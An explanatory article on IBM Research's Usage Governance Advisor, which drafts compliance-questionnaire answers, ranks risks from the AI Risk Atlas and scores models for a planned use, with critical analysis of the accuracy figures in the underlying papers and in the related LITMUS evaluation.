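# The Usage Governance Advisor: IBM Research's tool for deriving AI governance steps from an intended use

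## What the tool does and why IBM built it

The Usage Governance Advisor is an experimental software tool from IBM Research. It helps an organisation judge whether it can use a language model for a particular purpose, and on what conditions. The user enters a description of the planned use in ordinary words, called the intent. The tool uses the intent to draft answers to a compliance questionnaire, rank the risks of that use, recommend models and tests, and propose safeguards. People review the results and make the decision.

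### Why the use matters as much as the model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. Before a company uses one, business owners, risk officers and ethics officers typically have to approve it for the specific purpose. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025), a three-page demonstration paper, describes the manual work behind that approval. People collect the facts needed to judge the risks, then review the outcome and decide what to do about it. Much of this work uses compliance questionnaires, which make the applicant think through the risks and later serve as evidence for regulators.

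Many companies use models that others trained, so they never saw the training data and must rely on what the developer published. This information is scattered across benchmark results, which compare models by scoring them on a fixed set of test tasks, and prose documents such as the model card, in which a developer describes how it built a model and what the model is for. Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024), in *Usage Governance Advisor*, the longer preprint of the same title, treat what a model does and how its developer built it as equally matters of safety. A deployer needs to know whether users could extract personal information from the training data and whether the developer had licences for that data.

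IBM itself runs an approval procedure of this kind. IBM (2024) described it in a report on the fifth anniversary of its AI Ethics Board, the internal committee that reviews the company's AI work. In each business unit, staff called AI Ethics Focal Points review a proposed use first. They consider what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it for a harmful secondary purpose. If necessary, they refer the case to the Board.

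A fixed form is poorly suited to such questions because the same model carries different risks in different jobs. Daly, Rooney and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to produce toxic language. This hardly matters in entity extraction, where the model picks out names, dates or other items from a document, but it matters a good deal in text generation, where people read what the model writes. In the demonstration paper, Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues make the same point with a classification task. Toxic language is not a priority there because outsiders have no access to the model and software reduces its output to one of several labels.

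That holds for toxicity, but it doesn't make classification a low-risk use overall. A model that sorts loan applications can disadvantage one group without producing any offensive text. *Foundation models* (2024), a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board, calls unfairness in the decisions people make with a model's output "decision bias". So a description of the use should reorder the list of risks rather than simply shorten it.

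Daly had argued for this approach while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. At an event in Zurich, she called usage a "first class citizen" in IBM's model of governance, according to TechRadar's *Defining fairness*. The article also reported that companies were hesitating to adopt language models, partly because of the cost of governing them.

By November 2024, IBM's commercial software for overseeing AI, watsonx.governance, already included a risk questionnaire. According to IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models*, the software could copy risks that might apply into the record of a planned use, for the owner of that use to assess. The Usage Governance Advisor starts a step earlier, with a free-text description of the intended use, from which a language model drafts the questionnaire answers.

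### Authors and versions

Elizabeth Daly, the lead author, manages the Interactive AI Group at IBM Research, according to AI Ireland's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). She wrote the preprint with eleven IBM colleagues, including Michael Hind, who had also contributed to the Ethics Board's white paper. Daly described her aims in *Spotlight on Elizabeth Daly* (2026), a profile by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. She said that responsible AI need not be "an optional compliance burden that slows development".

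Two versions of a preprint and a demonstration paper describe the tool, and they differ on how finished it was. The team wrote of live production environments in version 1 of the preprint, dated 2 December 2024, but called the system a proof of concept in version 2, dated 23 January 2025. They marked the nine-page preprint as a workshop submission to AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. The demonstration paper, with ten of the twelve authors, appeared in the proceedings of the main conference, AAAI-25, on 11 April 2025.

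The texts also differ on guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs while it is in use. The preprint describes a component that recommends them, but Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues list them under future work in the demonstration paper. It is therefore unclear how much of that component was working in early 2025. The demonstration paper names no organisation that had adopted the tool, so "proof of concept" is the safer description.

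### The AI Risk Atlas

The tool ranks risks from the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's published risk taxonomy (an organised list of named and defined risks). The Atlas grew out of the Ethics Board's February 2024 white paper on foundation models, which are AI models, including LLMs, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The paper sorted risks by whether they arise from a model's inputs, its outputs, or other challenges. By November 2024 the Atlas listed more than 60 risks.

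According to *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM Research had built toolkits before generative AI spread to measure problems such as unfairness in older kinds of model, but these did not cover new problems such as prompt-based attacks. Researchers and the public were finding risks faster than anyone could measure them. IBM wanted a shared vocabulary, a way to see which risks still lacked a measurement or a remedy, and a basis for working out which risks matter for which use. The Usage Governance Advisor addresses the last of these aims.

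The Atlas sorts risks into four categories according to where they originate:

- Input risks come from the data used to build the model. Data bias is one: historical and social prejudice in the training data can lead to skewed output. The published list labels this category "training data".
- Inference risks arise when somebody runs the model. In a prompt injection attack, for instance, an attacker manipulates the text that goes into the model so that it produces unexpected output. The white paper had filed these risks under input.
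- Output risks concern what the model produces and what people do with it, from toxic language to over-reliance, where a person trusts an answer that is probably wrong.
- Non-technical risks include legal, organisational and social matters. Unrepresentative testing belongs here: a company may test a model under conditions unlike those in which it will run.

Each entry also has a tag. The online edition of IBM's *AI risk atlas* uses "traditional" for risks that older AI systems share, "amplified" for those that generative AI makes worse, and "specific" for those that are new with generative AI.

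The entry for hallucination shows the format. IBM classifies hallucination as an output risk, tags it "specific", and defines it as content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the model's training data or its input. The entry then explains that false output can mislead users and end up in other documents. It includes an example from the press, in which a lawyer filed a brief in a US federal court with fake precedents that ChatGPT had produced. The lawyer had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real and relied on its confirmation without checking. The court imposed sanctions. The entry ends with related terms in other taxonomies, such as "confabulation" in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

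The white paper had defined hallucination as generating inaccurate or untruthful content. The Atlas's addition makes the material the model received the standard, so a model that faithfully repeats an outdated medical leaflet is arguably not hallucinating, even though its answer is wrong.

Because the catalogue's entries are short written definitions, a language model can compare them with a description of a planned use. The entries contain no figures for likelihood or severity, so any ranking has to come from the details of the use. In July 2025 Bagehorn and colleagues added a fifth category for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions with some autonomy. That category accounts for 22 of the 95 risks in their revised chart.

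### A medical chatbot, from intent to report

Daly, Rooney and colleagues illustrate the tool with a chatbot for medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A person first types in the intent, and every later step depends on this text. If it doesn't specify that patients, not nurses, will read the chatbot's replies, the later steps start from a wrong idea of how the chatbot will be used. The Atlas has an entry for this problem, "incomplete usage definition".

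An LLM then drafts answers to the compliance questionnaire. One question is about the category of use, such as classification, summarisation or question answering. Others are about the input the model will receive and whether it includes personal information, as a triage chatbot's input almost certainly does. The developers steer the drafts with few-shot prompting, which means showing the LLM worked examples before the real question. For harder questions, they add chain-of-thought examples, which spell out the reasoning that leads to an answer.

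Here a person first checks the tool's draft answers and can confirm or change them. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully people read. A busy applicant may approve a plausible draft without checking it carefully, which fits the Atlas's definition of over-reliance.

The tool next uses an LLM-as-a-judge, a language model that classifies or grades text against stated criteria, to compare the intent and the answers with the risks in the Atlas. Some of these risks plainly apply to triage, including hallucination, the exposure of personal information and "incomplete advice". In the last of these, a model advises without enough information and someone is harmed by following it; Bagehorn and colleagues' example is incorrect medical advice. The answers can also lower a risk's ranking, for example if they describe how staff will supervise the chatbot, so correcting the questionnaire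 can change the ranking.

Once the risks are ranked, the tool looks for a suitable model. It searches a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them, which here covers models, datasets, licences, risks and test results. The graph's structure comes from an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations allowed between them. The search also takes account of the customer policy, which people set to specify which risks matter most to the deploying organisation and what it will accept. If the chatbot's developers already have a model in mind, they can compare it with the tool's recommendation.

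If the graph lacks information about a model, the tool can suggest running a benchmark or asking the vendor. The tool runs only the tests linked to the high-ranking risks, since running every test for every use would take too long. Risk officers then use the results to judge whether the model is appropriate for triage. Some risks, such as a lack of transparency, have no automatic test, and the remedy may be to make sure the model is properly documented.

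According to the preprint, the tool may also propose a task for staff or a guardrail, such as a filter that blocks harmful replies before a patient sees them. The organisation can mark the risk as resolved only after someone has implemented, documented and assessed the task or guardrail.

Finally, the tool stores the details of the use and the risk reports, so that auditors can later see what the organisation knew when it approved the chatbot. The tool updates this record with new test results and uses it to inform later recommendations, so a team planning a similar chatbot could start from the models that the triage project had already assessed.

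## Turning a description of use into a ranked list of risks

A language model drafts answers to the questionnaire based on the intended use. A judge model then uses those answers to identify and rate risks, so a wrong answer can distort the ranking.

### Drafting the answers

The questionnaire has three types of question. For multiple-choice questions, the model picks from a list, such as the eight categories of use that range from classification to "other". Binary questions, such as "Does the context include personal information?", take a yes or no. Free-form questions, such as what input the model will receive, take a written answer.

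In the preprint, Daly and colleagues illustrate the prompts with a competitive analysis. A company wants generative AI to read a client's requests for proposals, meeting notes and transcripts, then recommend and summarise relevant information about competitors. The prompt for the category question includes this intent as a worked example, with the answer "Generation and Summarization" and a short explanation that the AI will write new insights and recommendations as well as summaries. The explanation is the chain-of-thought element, because it gives the reason both categories apply. The model then answers the same question about a new intent.

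The competitive analysis also illustrates a free-form question about what input to expect. The model answers "Text" and then describes the client documents at some length. Such a long answer is hard to mark right or wrong, so for the test the developers reduced it to a bullet point naming the documents.

More of these worked examples appear in IBM's *Auto assist questionnaire*, a guide to the same feature in Risk Atlas Nexus (since renamed AI Atlas Nexus), IBM's open-source library for linking uses, risks, tests and safeguards. In one example, the intent is to optimise supply chains in investment banks. The correct domain is "Strategy", and the explanation helps the model avoid "Financial" by noting that the work is about supply chains, even though the organisation is a bank. Each example also has a label for how directly the intent supports the answer. Reviewers could use these labels to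 decide which drafts to check first, though the same model writes both the draft and its label.

In a run in the guide without worked examples, a small IBM model made several mistakes. The intent was to help customer-support agents with personalised replies and summaries of claims. The model classified this as "Risk and Compliance", although "Customer service/support" was the first option on the list. For the question about techniques, it named nearly every option, including image segmentation and reinforcement learning. It also gave the system's purpose as assisting "as a compliance officer", which the intent doesn't mention.

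When given worked examples, the same model correctly placed a different intent, sentiment analysis of social media, under "Marketing" and named text classification as a technique. The two runs used different intents, so comparing them doesn't show how much the examples helped.

### How accurate the drafts were

Daly and colleagues measured this for the original tool. They used a language model to generate 42 intents with answers, which they checked against human annotations. They then tested granite-3-8b-instruct, an IBM model with about eight billion parameters, without worked examples ("zero-shot") and with them. The scores are the fraction of correct answers.

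| Question type | Zero-shot | With worked examples, one answer | With worked examples, user chooses from a short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice (dropdown) | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.915 |
| Binary | 0.60 | 0.81 | not applicable |
| Free-form | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.905 |

Worked examples helped most with the dropdown questions. The gain for free-form questions is less certain. If the developers tested each question on all 42 intents, a rise from 0.73 to 0.81 means three or four more correct answers per question. They don't report a margin of error or the number of questions of each type.

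For the short-list scores, the model could suggest up to two more answers than the correct number, and the developers counted a longer list as wrong. A high score therefore means the list usually included the right answer. The user still has to pick it, and Daly and colleagues report no test of whether users do. Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. For a question with eight options and one correct answer, a single random pick succeeds 12.5% of the time, while three random picks include the answer 37.5% of the time.

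A short list can't help with yes-or-no questions, so about one in five of the draft answers to them was wrong. Some of these errors could be serious. For example, a privacy risk may drop down the ranking if the model wrongly answers "no" to the question about personal information and nobody corrects it.

The synthetic intents may also have made the task easier, because a language model tends to write complete, orderly descriptions, while a busy applicant might type one vague line. The competitive analysis served as both a worked example and an illustration of the test, though for different questions. Daly and colleagues don't report whether they otherwise kept examples and test cases separate.

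These are 2024 results from a small model, and a current model would probably draft better answers. IBM's newer guide doesn't measure how much better. In its code, a second model scores draft answers from 1 to 5, but that model receives only the draft and its explanation, with no correct answer for comparison. Plausible answers can therefore score well on this measure, which IBM calls "likely relevance", whether or not they are right.

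### Linking answers to risks

Identifying the risks is a separate problem from drafting the answers. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have produced plenty of risk taxonomies and benchmarks but little guidance on which risks matter for a given use.

The Usage Governance Advisor uses an LLM-as-a-judge to compare each question and its answer with the risk descriptions in the AI Risk Atlas. The judge determines which risks are relevant and whether the answer makes each one more or less of a concern. For the triage chatbot, answering "yes" to a question about personal information would raise the risk of exposing that information. A written answer explaining that a nurse reviews every reply would lower the risk of incomplete advice.

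The judge can assess such oversight only from the applicant's description. An applicant who promises careful supervision could get a lower risk ranking than one who admits that staff will be too busy to provide it, even if both end up providing the same supervision.

The judge then rates each risk High, Medium or Low according to its potential impact. The prompt contains the question, the answer, a description of the risk and the model's average score on tests for that risk. The judge has to explain each rating, so a reviewer can see the reasoning and object to it.

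The sample prompt contains only one question and answer, although several answers may be relevant to the same risk. In the triage case, one answer might be that patients will read the replies directly and another that a nurse will check them first. Daly and colleagues don't explain how the tool would combine these answers into a single rating.

### A severity rating that mixes two risks

The one severity rating printed in the preprint appears to contain a mistake. The question is whether "the context" includes personal information, and the answer is yes, but the risk described is that the model might disclose personal information from its training or fine-tuning data. The test score is 52%.

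The judge's reply is "Medium", with the explanation that the question asks about personal information in training or fine-tuning data. That explanation is wrong. The question most naturally refers to the situation in which people use the model or the material they give it. The reply has mixed up the question with the risk description.

The two problems have different causes and remedies. A triage chatbot receives patients' symptoms and medical histories while running, and the hospital can limit what patients enter and who sees the records. If the model's developer trained it on personal records years earlier, the hospital can do little except test the model or choose another. Piorkowski and colleagues therefore separate the risks that come from the context of use, the training data, the model and the prompt, and recommend that the people who know each source best assess its risks.

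If the hospital later fine-tunes the model on its patients' conversations, personal information from the chats becomes training data. But nothing in the printed example indicates that anyone plans to do this.

The rating also seems to follow the test score closely. The judge's output describes 52% as "a moderate level of risk", though the prompt includes no scale for interpreting the number. The output includes a reasonable caveat that details about the information or the context could raise the risk, but the rating is given without those details.

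The preprint has no figures on how often such mistakes occur, and one example isn't enough to estimate it. Daly and colleagues tested the questionnaire drafts and the extraction of facts from model documents, but did not measure whether the tool identified the right risks or rated their severity correctly.

### How IBM's later software identifies risks

IBM kept the judge model when it built Risk Atlas Nexus. Bagehorn and colleagues use the model to decide which risks to consider for a use and to tag research papers and datasets with the risks they concern. According to IBM's *Risk identification*, another guide to the library, the software can now list risks directly from a description of use, without questionnaire answers. The user chooses a taxonomy and can limit the number of risks.

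Worked examples still guide the model by default, so a poor example can lead to a poor list. The guide's sample custom example is a medical triage chatbot much like the one in the preprint. It lists twelve risks, including "incomplete advice" and "data bias", but not hallucination or the exposure of personal information. A model that follows this example may well omit the same two risks when it assesses a similar chatbot.

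The library handles severity differently, using a function that Salwala describes in *Risk categorization*. The function classifies the whole use under the EU AI Act, with labels such as "Prohibited", "High Risk" and "Limited or Low Risk". In the examples, a tool for customer-support agents is classed as limited or low risk, and a system that assesses students' performance and their eligibility for loans as high risk. An organisation can use the label to see how strictly the law may treat the use, but not to rank hallucination against data bias within that use.

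In *Risk Atlas Nexus*, Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a language model making the first assessment and users reviewing it, as in the original tool. The paper reports positive informal feedback on an online demonstration, but no measure of whether the risks the demonstration lists are correct.

*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far the results depend on the description. The researchers used Risk Atlas Nexus to assess three invented uses from the positions of different people, such as surgeons, patients and family members for a medical diagnosis assistant. They wrote each person into the description and reworded it in six ways. To avoid "brittle, prompt-specific risks", they kept a risk only if it appeared for every rewording that produced any risks.

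They counted a conflict whenever a risk applied to one person but not to another. They found conflicts for 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 in an autonomous vehicle and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis. Some of these conflicts may exist only because a risk had to appear in every rewording to count for a person. The people were only descriptions in a prompt, and nobody checked the predictions against correct answers. Still, an organisation that describes its chatbot only from the nurses' side could plausibly get a different list of risks than if it also mentioned the patients.

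### LITMUS: checking risks against published evidence

Five IBM researchers test risk identification more directly in *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026). They criticise the kind of prompting that the Usage Governance Advisor relies on, writing that few-shot and chain-of-thought methods are highly sensitive to the choice of examples and the design of the prompt. Such methods can also produce plausible assessments without sources that a reviewer could check.

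LITMUS, their alternative, searches for evidence about one risk in one use at a time:

1. It turns the use and the risk into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in in-vehicle speech commands".
2. A language model splits the claim into smaller claims about parts of the use and replaces any vague references with full names.
3. LITMUS runs a Google search for each smaller claim and collects passages from the results.
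4. It assesses whether the passages support or contradict the claim, and combines these judgements in a probability model. A smaller claim counts as supported if it is more likely to be true than false given the passages.
5. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS concludes that the risk is relevant. Otherwise it classes the evidence as contradicting the risk, even if the search simply found too little.

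For the speech-command example, LITMUS produced two smaller claims and found support for both. One source, an article on bias in automatic speech recognition, was directly relevant. Others were about discrimination by self-driving vehicles, which is a different problem, but a reviewer can see this and discount them.

To test the method, Tirupathi and colleagues took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. A language model removed the companies' names and rewrote each incident as a planned use. The database has no examples of risks that don't apply to a use, so the researchers asked ChatGPT for 120 pairs of a use and an irrelevant risk, five for each of the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, another risk taxonomy. One pairs an offline spell-checker with environmental harm.

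The researchers compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. Each method assessed every pair of use and risk twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it doesn't. Ideally, a method would reach the same conclusion about the risk with either wording.

| Wording of the claim | Method | False positives (of 120 no-risk pairs) | Missed risks (of 200 incidents) |
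|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 1 |
| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 33 | 4 |
| "is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 55 | 0 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 11 | 23 |

With the positive wording, searching for evidence did not improve accuracy. With the negative wording, GPT-OSS-120B found a risk in almost half of the pairs that supposedly had none, while LITMUS did so in fewer than a tenth. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is not sensitive to how the claim is worded. That is true of its total errors, which went from 37 with the positive wording to 34 with the negative, but the kinds of error changed. False positives fell by two thirds, and missed risks rose from 4 to 23. The paper also reports LITMUS's accuracy with the negative wording as 0.94, but the counts give 286 correct out of 320, or 0.89.

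Which method is better depends on how the list will be used. A false positive takes some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer may never see a missed risk, so GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to flag many risks has some merit. However, a list that includes nearly every risk is little help in deciding what to test first.

All of the no-risk cases are synthetic, which limits what the false-positive counts can show. ChatGPT wrote some of the scenarios with safeguards built in, unlike how an applicant would describe a real project. Some of the labels are also disputable, so some of LITMUS's "false" positives may be correct. For example, one scenario calculates credit eligibility only from records of monetary flows, and the dataset treats unfair discrimination as irrelevant to it. But income and spending can differ between groups, so such a system could still disadvantage one of them.

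The incident cases have a different weakness. LITMUS searches the live web, so it may find coverage of the incident that an anonymised description is based on. A company planning a new use of AI would have no such coverage.

Three experts also reviewed 50 of LITMUS's records. They judged whether each smaller claim fitted the intended use, whether the evidence was relevant, and whether LITMUS had correctly classed it as support or contradiction. LITMUS matched the majority view in 129 of 146 judgements, or 88.4%. The majority view is a fairly weak standard, though, because the experts agreed with one another only 72% of the time on average, and only 62% of the time on whether the evidence supported the claim. The review covered how LITMUS handled evidence, not whether it had found all the risks of a use.

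The clearest advantage of LITMUS is that it cites real sources. The researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B and found that only a third had the title of a real paper or report. LITMUS links to pages that a reviewer can open, but it doesn't rate their credibility, and its results can include company blogs as well as academic articles.

LITMUS can miss a risk even when it finds relevant sources. One of the risks it missed came from Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying division after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS searched for evidence that a house-price model might lack capability or robustness, found research on highly accurate models, and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. But the accuracy of models in published studies was little evidence of how the model would perform in Zillow's business.

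LITMUS is weakest on risks that have little published evidence so far. Few publications discuss the dangers of several AI agents interacting, for example, so LITMUS tends to class that risk as unsupported even where it applies. Tirupathi and colleagues advise users to treat such results as gaps in the evidence and to rely on experts to anticipate new hazards. LITMUS also doesn't estimate likelihood or impact, so it can't be used to check the High, Medium and Low ratings in the Usage Governance Advisor.

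## Collecting facts about models and choosing one

The ranked risks show an organisation what to look for in a model. To compare models, the tool needs facts about each one, such as who built it, what data went into it, which licence applies and how it scored in tests. It stores these facts in the knowledge graph.

### The ontology

Daly and colleagues built the ontology, which sets the graph's structure, on AIRO, a vocabulary for AI risks that Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis published in 2022, based on the proposed EU AI Act and international risk management standards. The main kinds of entry are:

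- AI systems, which consist of one or more models. IBM's *ai-risk-ontology*, the published version, gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that uses several GPT models.
- Models, with links to the datasets that developers trained them on.
- Licences, which can apply to models or datasets.
- Evaluations, such as benchmarks and questionnaires, and the results of each evaluation for a particular model.
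- Risks, which belong to a taxonomy and have links to the evaluations that measure them.

Models and datasets have separate licences because permission to use a model doesn't mean its developer had the right to use the training data. The graph can record that permission to use the model is clear but the developer's right to use the data is unknown.

### Matching different lists of risks

The tool uses the AI Risk Atlas by default, but other organisations use different lists. Daly and colleagues therefore linked the Atlas to the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the MIT AI Risk Repository, and a top-ten list for LLM applications from OWASP, a software security organisation.

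These lists divide up risks differently. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), the Atlas sorts risks by origin, while the MIT repository covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorts them both by cause and by kind of harm. Entries also vary in breadth, so a single NIST entry may cover several in the Atlas. Matching entries one to one would hide these differences.

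Instead, the team graded the links with SKOS, a web standard for connecting vocabularies. The definitions below follow W3C's *SKOS Reference*, and the examples come from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to the later library.

| Grade | Meaning | Atlas entry | Linked entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Interchangeable in a wide range of searches | Impact on the environment | NIST: environmental impacts |
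| Close | Similar enough to be interchangeable in some searches | Toxic output | NIST: dangerous, violent or hateful content |
| Broad | The linked entry is wider | Evasion attack (small changes to the input that cause wrong results) | NIST: information security |
| Related | Associated, with neither entry wider than the other | Toxic output | MIT: exposure to toxic content |

Some of these grades are debatable. MIT's definition of toxic content includes hate speech, profanity, pornography, extremism and illegal acts. It seems to cover everything in the Atlas's "toxic output" and more, so "broad" might be a better grade than "related".

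Only exact matches carry over from one link to the next. For example, the Atlas's "toxic output" is a close match for NIST's "dangerous, violent or hateful content", which IBM's mappings treat as broader than the Atlas's "harmful code generation". These links don't imply that toxic output includes harmful code. Software that treated every link as an equivalence could count a test for abusive language as a test of generated code.

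The Atlas entry for hallucination is another example. Bagehorn and colleagues list OWASP's "overreliance" as a related risk, but hallucination concerns the model's output, while overreliance concerns how people treat that output. A hospital could measure how often its triage chatbot invents facts and still not know whether nurses check the replies.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which presents another list of risks, describes the Atlas as one of the most operationally serious published frameworks, but argues that sorting risks by stage makes them harder to match to regulation, because regulators organise by type of harm. A compliance officer concerned with privacy, for example, would have to look under input risks for "personal information in data" and under inference risks for "extraction attack". The graded links help with individual entries, but someone still has to gather the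 relevant entries.

Vejsbjerg and colleagues report that the later library contains nine taxonomies. Its software can suggest new links by comparing the meanings of risk definitions or by asking a language model. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* says it is essential that a person verify these suggestions.

### Extracting facts from documents

The tool uses a language model to turn model cards and other prose documents into entries in the graph. Daly and colleagues describe four steps:

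1. The tool classifies the document and uses the frequency of terms to find its main subject, such as a particular model. It then needs only the relevant part of the ontology.
2. It splits the text into chunks, following the document's sections where possible. Each chunk has a label with its section title and position, and overlaps slightly with its neighbours so that facts near a boundary keep their context.
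3. The language model picks out entities in each chunk and identifies which ones are related, such as a model and its licence.
4. The tool stores the facts in one graph. A second graph records where each fact came from and how confident the tool is that it is true.

To simplify the third step, the tool records only that two entities are related and infers the type of relationship from the ontology. This works well for a model and a licence, but it could go wrong with a dataset, since a model card may name one dataset used for training and another for testing. Organisations pose a similar problem in IBM's published ontology, where a company may provide, distribute, deploy or import a model.

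With the second graph, a reviewer who doubts a fact can look up the passage it came from. The passage may be wrong, because it is often the developer's description of its product. The preprint doesn't explain how the tool calculates confidence.

### Testing the extraction

Daly and colleagues tested this process on one document, the model card for IBM's granite-8b-code-base-4k. They extracted the correct facts by hand and compared them with the output of several methods. Each fact was a "triple", meaning two entities and the relationship between them.

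They used three measures. Precision is the fraction of extracted triples that are in the hand-made list, and recall is the fraction of the hand-made list that the method found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.88 give an F1 of 0.82. A method that extracts everything may have high recall, but its low precision will lower its F1.

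At first, the developers counted a triple as correct only if it exactly matched one in the hand-made list. This was too strict, because if the list had IBM Research first and the model second, a triple with the two reversed counted as wrong. They then added a judge model, granite-3-8b-instruct, to recognise equivalent triples.

| Method | F1, exact match | F1, with judge |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of relevant passages, Mixtral | 0.19 | 0.66 |
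| Custom prompt, Mixtral | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Custom prompt, Granite | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The developers also tried two ready-made extraction tools with it. Running the tools several times and combining the results improved recall, but the gains stopped after two to four runs. With the judge, both tools reached an F1 of 0.73.

Daly and colleagues also report a single F1 score of 0.92 for an "overfitted prompt", presumably one tailored to this model card. They don't say whether that result relied on the judge. The score is ten points above the next best, but it is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate of performance on other documents.

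These gaps may reflect very few facts. Every recall score in the preprint is a multiple of 0.04, which suggests that the hand-made list had 25 triples. If so, the custom prompt with the judge found 22 of them using Mixtral and 21 using Granite, and the overfitted prompt found 23. The two models would then differ by one fact in one document, which is no basis for preferring either.

The judge makes a much larger difference than the choice of model, so the results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. Daly and colleagues write that it was correct around 80% of the time. If they mean that one in five of its decisions was wrong, that error rate is larger than most of the gaps between methods. The judge was also the same Granite model that produced some of the triples.

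With exact matching, the custom Mixtral prompt had a recall of 0.48 and a precision of 0.17. For a list of 25 facts, these scores imply about 12 matches among roughly 70 extracted triples. If the judge assessed the same 70, its precision of 0.77 means it accepted about 54 of them, more than twice the number of facts in the list. The published scores don't show whether the output repeated facts in different words or the judge was too lenient.

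A current model would probably do better than these models from 2023 and 2024. But IBM's model card may have been an easy case. Other developers' documents vary widely in layout and detail, so the test can't show how well the process handles them.

### What developers leave out

Even perfect extraction can't recover facts that a developer never wrote down. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as of July 2024. They found sections on topics such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse in only 64,116 cards, or 14%.

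About 85% of these sections had no substantive information about risks, usually because the developer had left the template's instructions in place. That leaves 9,668 cards with such information, about 2% of the total. Many of them repeated the same text, and some of the risks they named were as vague as "makes mistakes".

The researchers also compared the risks in the cards with those in the MIT repository and with harms in the AI Incident Database. Misuse by malicious actors made up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned but over 22% of recorded incidents. Privacy and security made up 3% of the risks mentioned and 8% of incidents, while bias and toxicity made up 44% of the risks mentioned and 27% of incidents.

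The incident database depends on what the media report, so these percentages don't measure how common each harm is. Hugging Face also hosts many minor variants of other models, and a company choosing between a few major models would probably find better documents. Still, the hospital with the triage chatbot would want privacy information, which developers seldom provide, so the tool would often have to treat it as unknown.

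### How the tool scores models

Benchmarks use different scales, so their results are hard to combine. Daly and colleagues convert each result to one of three numbers by comparing it with the average for a set of reference models. A model gets 1 if it is above average, 0 if it is average and −1 if it is below. The customer policy gives each risk a weight, and the tool calculates a weighted average:

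total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here, s is a model's score for a risk and w is that risk's weight. A higher total means a less risky model.

In this invented example, a hospital is comparing two models for its triage chatbot and gives the most weight to hallucination. The percentages are the share of test questions each model handles safely. "Average" in this example means within three percentage points of the reference models.

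| Risk | Weight | Reference average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.5 | 70% | 74% → 1 | 72% → 0 |
| Exposing personal information | 0.3 | 90% | 60% → −1 | 91% → 0 |
| Toxic output | 0.2 | 95% | 99% → 1 | 99% → 1 |
| Total | | | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks above model B, although it exposes personal information in 40% of the privacy tests, compared with 9% for model B. On the scale, its 30-point shortfall on privacy amounts to one step, the same as its four-point lead on hallucination. Its good scores on the other two risks then outweigh its bad privacy score.

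The scale also doesn't measure whether a model is safe enough. Model A gets the top score for hallucination even though it fails 26% of the tests, which may be far too many for medical advice. If the reference models improve, a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

Daly and colleagues don't specify how wide the "average" band is, and its width can determine which model wins. If the hospital widened it from three points to five, model A would get 0, −1 and 0, for a total of −0.3. Model B would get 0 for every risk and win.

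A minimum standard for each risk would prevent some of these problems. In the demonstration paper, Daly and colleagues describe the customer policy as a set of thresholds for how much of each risk the organisation will tolerate. For example, a rule that no model may score below average on privacy would exclude model A whatever its total. Neither paper explains how the thresholds and weights work together.

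### Licences and other facts without a score

For facts that aren't matters of degree, Daly and colleagues use 1 for "known and acceptable", 0 for "not known" and −1 for "known and unacceptable". The deploying organisation decides what is acceptable. It might approve a list of licences, or accept a vendor's claim to have had permission to use all of its training data.

The tool can use these facts to filter out models before it compares the rest. For example, it could reject a model with an unacceptable licence, however well that model did on benchmarks.

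Most model cards contain little information, so how the filter treats unknown facts matters more. If it removes only models with a −1, it rejects a model whose developer admits to using unlicensed data but keeps one whose developer discloses nothing. If it also removes models with a 0, the hospital may have few candidates left. The preprint leaves this choice open. For high-ranking risks, it would be sensible for the hospital to ask the vendor about unknown facts.

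### Choosing tests and comparing models

The tool selects benchmarks through Unitxt, an open-source framework for preparing test data and evaluating generative models. It links risks in the Atlas to tests in Unitxt. The developers regenerate the catalogue of tests frequently to include new benchmarks, and organisations can add their own.

A link between a risk and a test is only useful if the test measures that risk. For hallucination, the demonstration paper by Daly and colleagues cites TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. But a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data would fail TruthfulQA without hallucinating in the Atlas's sense. TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether a triage chatbot invents symptoms that a patient never mentioned.

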